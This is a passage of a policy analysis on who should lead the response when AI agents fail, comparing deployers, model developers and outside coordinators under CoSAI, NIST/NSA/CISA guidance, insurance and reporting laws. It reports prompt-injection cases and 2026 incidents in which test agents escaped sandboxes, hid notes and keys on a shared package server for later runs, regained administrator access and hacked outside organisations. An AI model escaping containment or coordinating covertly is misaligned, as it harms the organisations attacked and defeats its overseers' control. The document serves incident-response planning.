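CoSAI illustrates the framework with a customer service chatbot connected to a database. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past the chatbot's safeguards, and the chatbot reveals customers' personal data. The framework divides accountability among four parties:

- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
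- The cloud or platform provider answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping one customer's processes separate from another's, which limit how far the damage can spread.
- The application developer answers for checking inputs, for the chatbot's safeguards and for the access controls that should have kept it away from the personal data.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, deciding which data the chatbot could reach and maintaining procedures for incident response.

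Four parties cover the five layers because the deploying organisation covers both the business and the information layer. If the retailer had built the chatbot itself, it would cover three layers.

CoSAI argues that, without such a division, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer and the application team blames the model. With it, the companies can ask which layer's controls failed and who has to repair each one. This should help with repairs. It should also help before an incident, because a company that knows it is responsible for access controls has a reason to test them. It helps less in the first hour of an incident, when nobody knows which control failed. Three of the four parties could also reasonably say that their controls worked as documented, since no model provider promises complete resistance to prompt injection.

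If a chatbot leaks information from a database, the deployer can contain the leak alone by disconnecting the two, without first finding out whether the model or the application was at fault. This supports the view that deployers should lead, although such a leak is unusually easy to contain because closing one connection stops the harm.

In its launch post, CoSAI acknowledges that responses to such leaks often stall because nobody has clear authority over detection, containment and repair. In the framework itself, CoSAI addresses command in an appendix of sample prompts, where readers are meant to give the framework to an AI model, describe the chatbot leak and ask the model to "create an incident command structure with primary/support roles". CoSAI prints the prompt without an answer, so each organisation has to work out its own structure.

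A sample table of interventions, also in the appendix, does mention a commander. In the table, operations staff redirect an agent that approaches a limit and pause one that breaches a policy. An incident commander halts an agent within ten seconds of a safety violation, and an executive orders an emergency shutdown. These are all job titles inside one organisation, and ten seconds would be too short to contact another organisation by telephone.

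### Who declares an incident under CoSAI's response framework

Seven months earlier, the coalition had published a separate guide to the response itself, CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which adapts the NIST stages to AI systems and divides duties between providers and consumers. Providers (model developers, agent developers and companies that host models) should make models robust and safe, secure the servers that run them and build in standard safeguards. Consumers (application developers and organisations that use AI) should control prompts and context, filter the application's inputs and outputs, monitor compliance and detect incidents. Detection is the only one of these duties that is clearly part of incident response, and CoSAI gives it to consumers. A retailer that follows the framework would therefore expect to be the one to detect the problem.

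The framework also includes an example table of roles, which organisations are supposed to adapt. An incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident, an AI engineer does the work of declaring it, and the legal and communications teams are informed. The commander is also accountable for taking a model offline, after consulting the legal team, while the engineer leads the technical investigation. The table has no column for an outside provider.

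The framework establishes who starts a response within a single company, but not across several, because each company that adopts it will have its own commander. The NIST stages leave the same gap. CoSAI partly recognises the problem, since it wants contracts to define incident roles across cloud services, model providers and the tools that run agents.

Some of the recommended steps also assume more control than a deployer normally has. The retailer can stop sending requests to a rented model but cannot take the model offline for anyone else. CoSAI advises responders to preserve evidence before containment, including a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), but a customer of a commercial model has no access to the weights. The advice on agents is more practical for a deployer. It recommends disabling the agent's tools, tightening authorisation and checking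 that the agent has only the permissions it needs. The retailer could do most of this through its platform.

All six sample playbooks in the framework deal with attacks, such as poisoned training data, prompt injection and stolen cloud credentials. CoSAI lists "rogue" agents and harmful outputs as types of incident, but a retailer whose agent started splitting refunds with no attacker involved would have to write its own playbook.

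### Reversibility before efficiency

Many of a deployer's best chances to contain an incident come before the agent starts work. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, from the United States (CISA and NSA), Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and, until security practices and standards mature, to put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency gains. They also advise limiting agents to low-risk tasks without sensitive data and never giving them broad access.

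The agencies advise vendors and operators to set agents to stop and ask a human when a situation is uncertain, to isolate agents so that a failure cannot spread, and to test procedures for detecting and containing a compromise. They say operators should classify each action by its likely impact and by how easily they could reverse it, and require human approval where an error would be serious. Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. The agencies also advise developers to make it possible to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well.

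A retailer whose agent issues refunds might hold each payment for a day before releasing it. Customers would wait longer, but if the agent went wrong, the retailer could cancel the held refunds without help from the payment provider. It could also cap the total that the agent may pay out in a day. Such measures strengthen the case for the deployer leading the response, because they reduce how much it needs from other companies during an incident. The retailer can also adopt them without the model developer's agreement.

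However, the agent's software is easier to reverse than its effects. If the retailer restores last week's version of the agent, customers still have the money the agent paid out, and the supplier's van is still on its way to collect a kettle.

One of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios closely resembles the refund agent. An organisation connects an agent that sorts customer support tickets to another company's scheduling component, and gives the component broad access without reviewing it properly. An attacker compromises the component, uses the agent's stored permissions to reach account functions, and then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The deployer makes most of the mistakes, which is a reason to make it responsible for preventing such incidents. But the attack begins inside another company's product, and evidence of the first step may be there too.

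In the agencies' procurement scenario, an attacker acts through a trusted agent and leaves logs that look legitimate, which delays detection. This weakens the argument that the deployer knows best which actions are wrong. The retailer knows its refund limit, but somebody still has to check payments against it. In another scenario, several agents approve payments together, and fragmented logs make it hard to tell which component caused an error. The agencies recommend unified logs and policies that define who owns the risk, but they do not say who should direct a response that involves several companies.

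### An incident that involves several components

Suppose the refund agent has been splitting refunds all night and passing returns to the supplier's agent. The identity service could cancel the agent's credentials at once. The platform wants to pause the agent first so that investigators can see what it was about to do. The payment provider wants a list of suspect refunds before it blocks any, because some customers did receive broken kettles. Meanwhile, the supplier's agent keeps booking collections. Even if each company is accountable for its own components and handles them well, someone still has to choose between stopping the payments immediately and preserving the evidence.

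The supplier is also a deployer, which is a further difficulty. If deployers lead, the retailer leads the response to its own agent's failure and the supplier leads the response to the collections. In a short passage on future developments, CoSAI expects deployments that cross organisations to need better coordination mechanisms and more shared responsibility, but it does not describe the mechanisms.

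A deployer may also lack the records it needs to understand the failure. The Japan AI Safety Institute describes an invented case in which a factory's planning agent reads an outside report containing hidden instructions and sends out an unauthorised shipment overnight, before staff notice. When the company asks its suppliers what happened, the model developer replies that the model is normal, and the agent's provider says only that there was an unexpected command. The investigation stalls, and the company goes back to human planning. The institute wrote this case to promote its own approach to monitoring AI. It shows how an investigation could fail but is not evidence of how often that happens.

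The missing records hinder the investigation more than the containment. In another of the institute's invented cases, a call centre's AI system suddenly tells every customer that returns are free. The company can see that the answer is wrong, and it suspends the system without finding the cause. The institute considers this typical when an organisation can control an AI system but cannot observe how it works, because the organisation cannot isolate the faulty part and so shuts down everything. A retailer may be able to accept a day without automatic refunds. A hospital or a bank might find a complete shutdown much harder to accept, and would need the provider's records more.

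Many deployers may not be ready even for a complete shutdown. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people in these and related fields (*AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape*, 2026). Of these, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% believed they could do it within an hour. Some of the 56% may have colleagues who know, and an hour is only an estimate until someone tests it. Still, the result suggests that many organisations have not told their specialists how to stop the AI systems they use.

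Even a deployer with good controls may choose not to use them, as OpenAI's staff did in June when they let the test continue. A deployer loses money or time whenever it stops an agent, while outsiders may bear most of the harm if the agent keeps running. The threat of fines only partly corrects this, because a fine comes long after the decision and depends on someone discovering the harm.

### Appointing a commander and buying access

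A supporter of deployer leadership can reply that an incident commander can lead without controlling every system involved. In an ordinary security incident, the person in charge depends on cloud companies, telephone networks and outside investigators. A deployer could appoint a commander, get each provider's emergency number and pay for the logs and rapid help it would need. Its contracts could require providers to preserve records and act on the commander's requests. The retailer in the example above could then decide to pause the agent, save its state and cancel its credentials ten minutes later, and each company would know whose decision to follow.

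This is a good answer for a large deployer, but CoSAI's plan for adopting its framework would be a lot of work for a smaller one. The plan involves a committee with an executive sponsor and a separate lead for each of the five layers. In the first 30 days, an organisation lists all its AI systems and suppliers, reviews its contracts and starts negotiating responsibilities with suppliers. Over the next 90 days, it updates the contracts, writes response playbooks and tests coordination with its suppliers. CoSAI's incident response framework also calls for AI engineers, data scientists, security analysts, lawyers, business staff and communications specialists on the response team.

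A bank could probably staff all this, and its business is valuable enough for a platform to negotiate its terms. A retailer with 30 employees would have one person doing several of these jobs and would normally accept the platform's standard terms. The Japan AI Safety Institute cites a 2024 survey in which few small and medium-sized Japanese businesses had set up emergency procedures even for ordinary security incidents. Probably few of them could negotiate special access to a model developer's records.

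A large deployer can pay its own providers for faster support, but it may have no contract with the model developer if it reaches the model through a cloud host. It also has no authority over a customer's AI browser or over a stranger whose server its agent has entered. It can ask these parties for help, but they may reasonably want to make their own decisions about their systems.

A small retailer could pay its agent platform to provide the incident commander. The platform already sees each step the agent takes and probably has staff on duty at night. However, it might hesitate to stop a product it sells to thousands of other customers, or to blame its own software. The retailer would still have to tell the platform which refunds were wrong. If the retailer cannot find a provider willing to do this, it can limit the agent to actions that its own staff can stop and reverse, for example by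 letting the agent prepare refunds while a clerk releases them each morning.

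## The case for the model developer leading the response

A retailer can limit the damage from a faulty agent by holding refunds until morning, but it cannot repair a fault in the model. Suppose a developer updates its model on a Monday, and by Wednesday the refund agents of forty retailers have begun splitting large refunds into small ones. Each retailer sees only its own agent and will probably suspect the instructions it gave the agent. Some will rewrite those instructions, others will switch the agent off, and a few won't notice anything. If the retailers all use the developer's own service, the developer can compare their agents' calls to the model and see that the splitting began with the update.

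This view across customers is the main argument for letting the developer lead. The developer can also learn more about the cause, because it keeps earlier versions of the model and can run the same case on each until the behaviour changes. After the July incident, OpenAI reran its test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, and found that the models were far less likely to attack infrastructure. Customers could not have made that comparison because they have no access to a version with reduced safeguards.

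Usually only the developer can remove a fault in the model. Forty retailers could each add an instruction against splitting refunds, but the next retailer to use the model would start with the same fault. The developer can retrain the model or withdraw it. Withdrawal interrupts customers whose agents work well, so it makes sense to leave the decision with a company that can see how widespread the fault is.

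The case for the developer leading is strongest when its own test agent causes the harm, because the developer is then also the operator and nobody else can stop the agent at its source. This happened at several companies in 2026. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among those reporting that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred over the summer. Their estimate is a guess, since nobody has found these incidents, but they know how little the companies were monitoring.

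### The ten practices of October 2026

In guidance published on 16 October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA give the developer most of the work in such cases. They want organisations to consult the guidance's ten voluntary practices, grouped into five stages, throughout an incident. The table shows where each stage applies to the cases of 2026.

| Stage | Practices | A relevant moment in 2026 |
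|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | On 27 June no rule required OpenAI's staff to stop the test |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors | OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover the evaluations in which the incident began |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence; 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | On 19 July OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs |
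| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming agent activity | OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were soon back on the internet |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly | Services Australia waited at least 29 days for notice |

Much of the preparation involves limiting what an agent can reach. The agencies recommend giving agents only the access their tasks require, sending any network traffic through a monitored gateway and, where possible, using each machine for a single run. Organisations should also look for places where an agent could leave something behind for a later run. OpenAI's agents left notes, keys and code on a package server shared by many runs, so single-use machines might have prevented much of the July incident. The agencies want security staff to expect agents to "frequently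 locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

### Prearranged responses and shutdown

The practice closest to a trigger is a control policy. An organisation writes down how it intends to respond to each of a set of defined scenarios and builds the infrastructure to enforce those responses automatically. For example, weeks before a closed test, when nobody is waiting for the results, a developer might decide that if the agent reaches the internet, the run ends, the agent loses its credentials and a member of the security team gets a call.

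In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge whether agents using a package server as a message board were a serious problem. Under a control policy, they would only have had to recognise a listed scenario. But a policy covers only scenarios that somebody has thought of. Probably nobody at OpenAI would have listed this one before late May, but the company could have added it after an internal team saw the message board that month.

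NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend mechanisms to rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity after an incident or a near-miss. Including near-misses lets staff stop an agent that has only found a way out, without first proving that it harmed anyone.

Johnson reports that the agencies want companies to adopt "shut down policies" for deciding when to take a model or a test offline. They also want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once staff have told them about the risks. Requiring executive approval could slow down an overnight response. It seems more useful for restarts, which can wait until morning.

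The agencies' numbered list puts collecting evidence before shutdown, but they probably do not require that order, since they want organisations to apply all the practices throughout an incident. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026), a summary on an industrial security news site, joins the two practices with "then". A team that took this literally might leave a harmful agent running while it copied the logs. A developer can often collect evidence and shut agents down at the same time, because it records their reasoning and actions on its own servers.

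### Checks before a restart

OpenAI rebuilt the package server in early July and restarted the tests, but the agents were back on the internet within a day. The staff had repaired the part that failed, but the more important question was whether the same agents could still get out of the repaired environment. This shows why verification is a separate stage.

In such a check, human testers would try to break out first, perhaps followed by another agent. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend these exercises, known as red-teaming, before an organisation puts its controls into use. They advise using AI systems as attackers only where an action beyond the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. The check also has to cover whatever earlier runs left behind, because on 19 July agents regained administrator access with leftover keys.

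The developer is well placed to make these checks on its own servers. If the refund agent had failed, the developer could verify a corrected model, but it couldn't tell whether the retailer had cancelled the old credentials or whether the supplier's agent was still processing queued returns.

### Contact with affected parties and government

The agencies recommend that organisations create channels to receive reports of control incidents and information from affected third parties. OpenAI could have benefited from such a channel in July. By the time it and Hugging Face shared their findings, Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's package server and the outside storage account that the agents used. A developer that received such details could search its own records for them within minutes.

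However, an affected party has to suspect a particular developer before it can use that developer's channel. Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. It could have written to every large developer, but each would have had to take an unproven report seriously and search for the address. With a shared channel, the affected party would not have to guess which developer to contact.

NIST, NSA and CISA put coordination with affected parties first among the three reporting practices, followed by notice to government and public disclosure. The organisation that runs the agents is supposed to do all three. The practices are voluntary, so they create no duty to contact anyone and no deadline that a regulator could enforce. A developer that waited 29 days to warn a breached agency, as OpenAI did with Services Australia, would break no obligation under them.

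Mandatory reporting rules may eventually cover some of these incidents. In September, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act was expected to move forward soon, but key details remained uncertain (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). Such rules might well require a breached power company to report an intrusion before they require the same of the developer whose agent broke in. The government would then learn of the incident from the party that knows least about the agent, as happened when Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement.

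### Scope and deferred work

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the practices "primarily" for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long-horizon tasks (those with many steps over a long period) with limited human supervision. They add that the practices "may also apply to deployers of such SI agents". Hale describes the focus more narrowly, as especially on models before release and models with reduced safeguards.

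The refund agent does not fit this description well, because it completes short tasks and a clerk handles the exceptions. The retailer could usefully adopt some of the practices, such as limiting the agent's access and running drills, but it does not own the machines the agent runs on. In a press release four days after publication, NSA (2026) strongly encouraged "all organizations utilizing SI" to adopt the practices. A retailer that reads only the press release might conclude that the agencies had written the plan for it, when they wrote it mainly for laboratories.

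The agencies leave at least two subjects to future work:

- **Severity scores.** Some practices may apply only to sufficiently serious incidents, but the agencies have not yet provided a common scale. In the meantime, each organisation is supposed to set its own criteria and scores.
- **Red-teaming for critical systems.** The agencies have still to address how AI systems could test controls where a mistake might damage something critical.

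Because there is no common severity scale, a developer could rate its agents' use of a nearly abandoned site such as DSEwiki as trivial and decide that it doesn't need to notify anyone. The site's owner might disagree after finding thousands of machine-written posts. A common scale would at least let outsiders check the developer's rating.

NIST plans more work on the division of roles. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), its 2 November bulletin on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, lists resources to help model developers prepare for incidents, an update of SP 800-61, and clearer coordination and responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. NIST therefore does not treat the October practices as settling who leads when a commercial agent fails.

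### Victims without a playbook

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece in TechRadar, Parnes (2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells incident response services, and so has a commercial interest in persuading potential victims that they need more help. Still, the July incident partly supports the criticism. Hugging Face had to detect the agents, cut them off and work out what they had taken, all before it knew whose they were. The October practices would have helped Hugging Face mainly by changing what OpenAI did.

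Under the definitions that NIST, NSA and CISA use, however, a control incident at one organisation can cause a cybersecurity incident at another. Hugging Face therefore had an ordinary cybersecurity incident, for which it could use SP 800-61. US federal civilian agencies also have standard procedures in CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024). More specific guidance has started to appear. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026), published on the same day as the TechRadar article, reports on new CISA guidance with defensive measures for government agencies and critical infrastructure.

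The reply is convincing about containment. Hugging Face contained the intrusion with the usual steps, none of which required knowing that the intruder was an AI agent. General guidance is less useful for dealing with the agent's operator. In a set of readiness questions for companies, the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, asks whether a company's response plan covers a breach by a vendor's internal test, including "who to call, what to request, and what you owe customers". Hugging Face's most useful request would have been for OpenAI to stop the runs and keep their records.

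The reply also fails for victims whose computers are untouched. The agencies' examples of control incidents outside computing include financial transactions, unauthorised contact with outsiders and the manipulation of physical equipment. If the refund agent sends a hundred false collection orders, the supplier loses a day of driver time without any breach of its systems. A cybersecurity playbook would be of little use to the supplier, whose only role in the October guidance is to be contacted by someone else.

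### What a developer can tell from a customer's calls

The July incident is a favourable case for developer leadership because OpenAI had set the agents' task and so knew what they were supposed to do. In a commercial deployment, a model developer sees only text, which might include an instruction to settle complaints politely, a customer's message about a kettle and a request to pay £80. If the retailer wrote its £100 limit into the instructions, the developer could in principle notice three such payments on one order, but if the limit is in a staff handbook, the payments look normal. Either way, the developer can't tell whether a clerk approved them by telephone.

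Stopping the agent requires even more local knowledge. Saul, who leads the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to incidents, advises organisations to prepare by listing the credentials their AI systems use, mapping where data flows and documenting how the systems fail. Saul (2026) also recommends a decision tree that sets out "what can you isolate without breaking production" and the consequences of doing nothing. Only the organisation using the agent can answer most of these questions. Calls from an agent that orders medicines for a hospital may look no more urgent to the developer than calls from one that sorts holiday photographs.

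A developer could ask its customers to register such facts in advance. This might work for a few hundred large customers with critical uses, but it seems unrealistic for every small company with an account. The answers would also go out of date whenever a customer connected a new tool.

In *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026), executives of companies that sell and install security products said that businesses can no longer assume that an AI provider's built-in safeguards meet their needs. These executives profit when businesses buy additional protection, but they acknowledged that the cases disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic may not apply broadly to businesses that do not test frontier models.

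### Privacy limits and models the developer does not host

The developer may not be allowed to read the calls at all. A bank or hospital may forbid the developer to keep its data, or allow the developer to look at it only in narrow circumstances. These restrictions protect patients and account holders every day, so it would be a mistake to abandon them for the sake of rare incidents. But they weaken the argument that the developer can see a failure across many customers, especially for customers with sensitive uses, who would benefit most from an early warning.

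Without reading the content, a developer may still see that error rates or the number of tool requests rose after an update, and it can ask affected customers for permission to look at particular calls. For the forty retailers, this would probably be enough to reveal a common problem, but only once some of them had complained, so the developer would be leading a response that its customers had started.

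The developer sees even less when customers reach the model through a cloud host, because the host holds the records of their calls. If a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the copies that others have downloaded. During the July response, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where the model's developer had no control over it. If a fault appeared in such a model, the developer could publish a warning and a corrected version, but each organisation running the old one would have to replace it.

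### The developer's interest in how it describes an incident

A developer that leads the response also has a large influence on how the cause of the incident is described. If forty refund agents fail, the developer can attribute the failure to a fault in its model or to unclear instructions from its customers. Blaming the model may lead to refunds, lawsuits and a withdrawn product, while blaming the instructions costs the developer very little. Often both explanations will be partly true, so the developer can easily choose the cheaper one in good faith.

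OpenAI left the DSEwiki episode undisclosed at a time when it treated misalignment largely as a research matter. The episode shows how much can depend on a developer's choice of whether to disclose, and an incident can go undisclosed without anyone trying to hide it.

CISA, the FBI and international partners have warned service providers about a similar temptation during major technology outages. According to ClearanceJobs, the agencies recommend starting with a factual summary for each audience that "avoids PR spin". A model developer could follow the same advice, but customers would still have difficulty checking a summary based on records that only the developer holds.

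Outside investigators are the obvious remedy, and NIST, NSA and CISA recommend partnerships with independent external auditors and evaluators. Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a small group of non-profits and private research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they do not use more established security firms. The criticism is only partly fair to OpenAI, which also had CrowdStrike validate its key findings about the July incident. Security firms may be less able to explain why a model behaved as it did, so there is a case for using both types of organisation.

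The scope of an investigation probably matters more than which firm conducts it. METR's investigation covered the behaviour of OpenAI's agents but not the company's response, so the public still depends mainly on OpenAI to explain why its staff let the test continue in June. An auditor could do more to offset the developer's conflict of interest if it could also examine the alerts, the staff's messages and the decisions about whom to tell.

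## The case for an outside coordinator

An auditor examines a developer's conduct after an incident, but the forty retailers would need outside help while their agents were still paying out. The developer can withdraw the update from its own service but has no say over the payment providers, the suppliers or the cloud hosts that run copies of the same model. Most of these companies have never dealt with one another and would not know whom to call at night.

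An outside coordinator could keep that list of contacts. It could also warn the retailers that had noticed nothing and decide the order in which the companies act. The order matters because the agents may react to each step. If the payment providers block refunds while the agents are still running, an agent with instructions to settle complaints quickly might start giving out store credit instead. It would be safer for the platforms to pause the agents first. The payment providers could then hold the suspect refunds, and the suppliers could cancel collections before the vans leave.

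An affected party with no contract would probably gain the most from an outside coordinator. Hugging Face lacked a shared channel in July, and a coordinator could have served as one. OpenAI might then have stopped its agents several days sooner, depending on when Hugging Face found the address of the package server.

### National response teams and sharing centres

Cybersecurity has had coordinators of this kind for decades. A national response team, usually part of a government, takes reports of attacks, warns other likely targets and puts victims in touch with companies that can help. CISA does much of this work in the United States. Industry sharing centres let their members, such as banks, exchange warnings.

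Suppose a bank finds that someone is attacking it from a rented server. It sends the server's address to its sharing centre, which removes the bank's name and passes the address to the other members so they can block it. The bank also tells the national team. If the server is abroad, the team contacts its counterpart in that country, which asks the hosting company to disconnect the machine. The hosting company can usually refuse. CISA can order US federal civilian agencies to secure their own systems, but it relies mostly on requests when dealing with private companies. Such requests often work, because the hosting company knows the sender and may need the same help next month.

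An address is less useful when an agent fails without breaking into anything. A split refund comes from the usual account with valid credentials, so there is nothing to block. The coordinator would have to circulate a description instead, such as several refunds on one order since Monday's update, each just below the approval limit. Someone has to compare reports from several providers to notice the pattern. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), which tests its criteria on ten incidents, suggests that providers could share the necessary data in anonymised form. In one of its examples, a cluster of incidents linked to Russian military intelligence, intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors found the connection without data from the AI systems, so a coordinator that listened only to AI companies would have missed it.

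The idea has support among specialists. In the rankings for *AI Security Priorities*, leaders from industry, government and civil society placed trusted systems for sharing threats and incidents second in importance, and coordinated response playbooks third in cost-effectiveness. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares countries partly by whether they have an emergency plan that covers AI, have arrangements for agencies to work together, and have run exercises with AI scenarios since 2024. These are sensible criteria, but a country could meet all of them and still have nobody who can reach a model developer outside working hours.

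### Government as the coordinator

The agenda for NIST's May workshop on AI incidents included a panel on roles and responsibilities "in the era of AI Agents", with a speaker from Hugging Face. In July, Hugging Face was trying to work out whose agents were on its servers.

NIST published its report on the workshop, Internal Report (IR) 8621, in November. According to NIST's bulletin, the report covers participants' views on current practice, existing guidance, gaps in preparedness and the roles of the organisations involved. The list of future work includes clearer roles for developers, deployers and users, evidence collection, and information sharing. NIST is a good place to work on these problems, but it writes standards and guidance and does not run an emergency service that a retailer could call.

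CISA already handles cybersecurity incidents and would be a more natural coordinator, but it is less clear which failures the government would take on. In their workshop slides, Raunak and Cihon proposed that NIST's guidance on misuse and malfunction should concentrate on harm, "particularly to national security and public safety". A live service with the same priorities would help a power company whose agent had started switching off substations, but would probably leave forty retailers to deal with their own refunds. That may be a reasonable use of public money, but most commercial failures would then need another coordinator.

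For now, developers do much of this work themselves. The October guidance treats notifying government only as a voluntary practice. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations by 30 September. OpenAI also set the criteria for who should get one, which covered, for example, organisations whose security controls its models had bypassed or whose online services they might have disrupted. A government body could check such criteria and confirm that the notices are genuine, since recipients could easily mistake an unexpected email about a runaway AI agent for a scam.

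### The Frontier Model Forum

The large developers already have a channel to one another. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards).
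- **Threats**, such as signs that a particular group is trying to break into or manipulate models.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including in biological weapons, hacking and model autonomy.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, under arrangements that protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. If one developer shares a jailbreak it has found, another can test it on its own models before anyone exploits it there. The Forum gives few details, so outsiders can't easily judge how much this sharing has helped.

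The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. The last row of the table applies them to the refund agents.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
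| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Refund example | The developer tells other developers what in its training led to split refunds | The developer notifies a regulator | Platforms pause the agents and payment providers hold refunds |

The members' agreement belongs in the first column. Its permitted use concerning incident response is improving response plans in advance. In its slides for the NIST workshop, the Frontier Model Forum stated that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". It expects the affected developer's own teams to lead the response, with help from lawyers, forensic specialists and, in serious cases, government agencies. The Forum's position is therefore closer to having the developer lead than to offering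 to coordinate the response itself.

The Forum could still become a useful coordinator. It has legal agreements with six companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are also large cloud hosts. If Hugging Face had been able to send its evidence to the Forum on 13 July, the Forum could have passed it to OpenAI and the other companies. But Hugging Face was not a member, and the Forum plans to expand first to other frontier AI companies, those that build the most capable models. Retailers and payment providers would presumably come much later, if at all. The Forum would also be in an awkward position if it had to press one of its members to withdraw a product.

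### Insurers and their response panels

A retailer with 30 employees is unlikely to have a contact at the Frontier Model Forum, but it may well have an insurer. In cyber insurance, a policyholder that discovers a breach can call a hotline at any hour. The insurer calls on a panel of lawyers it has approved in advance, known as breach coaches, who bring in forensic investigators and public relations consultants at rates the insurer has negotiated. The policyholder gets experts it would struggle to find by itself during a crisis, and the insurer keeps its losses down.

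In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues propose that insurers copy this arrangement for AI agents. They think the existing panels could handle the lawsuits and bad publicity, but not the agent itself. Someone has to work out how the agent is failing while it is still running, isolate it or return it to a safe state, and put in a temporary fix. They recommend that insurers approve panels of technical responders who know how companies normally set up agents and where those setups tend to break. Few such responders exist yet, but they expect new firms to appear or security firms such as CrowdStrike to take up the work.

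Several of the authors work for insurers, and Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. It is still the most practical of the three proposals for a small deployer, which would get a telephone number and a team without having to set up either. An insurer that covers many retailers might also be the first to notice the split refunds, if it saw a cluster of similar claims.

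But an insurer acts for its policyholder. The retailer's insurer would want to stop the refunds, while the supplier's insurer would want to stop the collections and make the retailer pay. Neither insurer has authority over the model developer.

Insurers also have reason to avoid covering the failures that need the most coordination. Trout and colleagues cite figures showing that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. They advise insurers to exclude such losses for now, since nobody knows how to insure them. With this exclusion, the forty retailers might get help with a badly configured agent but not with a fault in the model. Nobody would know which of these it was in the first few hours, so to be useful an insurer would have to send responders before the cause was settled.

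### What the reporting laws require

Legislators have put more effort into making developers report incidents than into deciding who should coordinate the response. Reporting deadlines vary a good deal, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In the EU's AI Act, a "provider" is the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

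| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or sooner when the danger is imminent | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Usually 15 days, and fewer for the gravest incidents | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, after a postponement |
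| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Their developers | Depends on severity, under a voluntary code of practice | Already |

Reporting deadlines don't require anyone to stop the agent. Under a 15-day rule, a developer could let an agent run for two weeks, report the incident on the last day and still meet the deadline, though it might break other laws by doing so. Under EU law, for example, providers of high-risk systems must also correct or withdraw faulty products, and regulators can order a withdrawal. But these rules concern the product and do not determine who cancels the credentials an agent holds at other companies, or who calls back the returns that a supplier's agent has accepted.

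The deadline also starts only when the company learns of the incident, which in the Medicare case may have been weeks after the intrusion. Once the report arrives, someone has to read it and decide what to do. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, lists how to triage incident information among the choices the state still has to make. The Frontier Model Forum warns against assuming that an authority that can receive reports can also act on them.

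Some serious incidents never reach the authority. California officials said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU does not require an outside investigation of such incidents or make developers share the lessons with the rest of the industry, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, a research organisation. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reports to near-misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it, because Hugging Face lacked that information.

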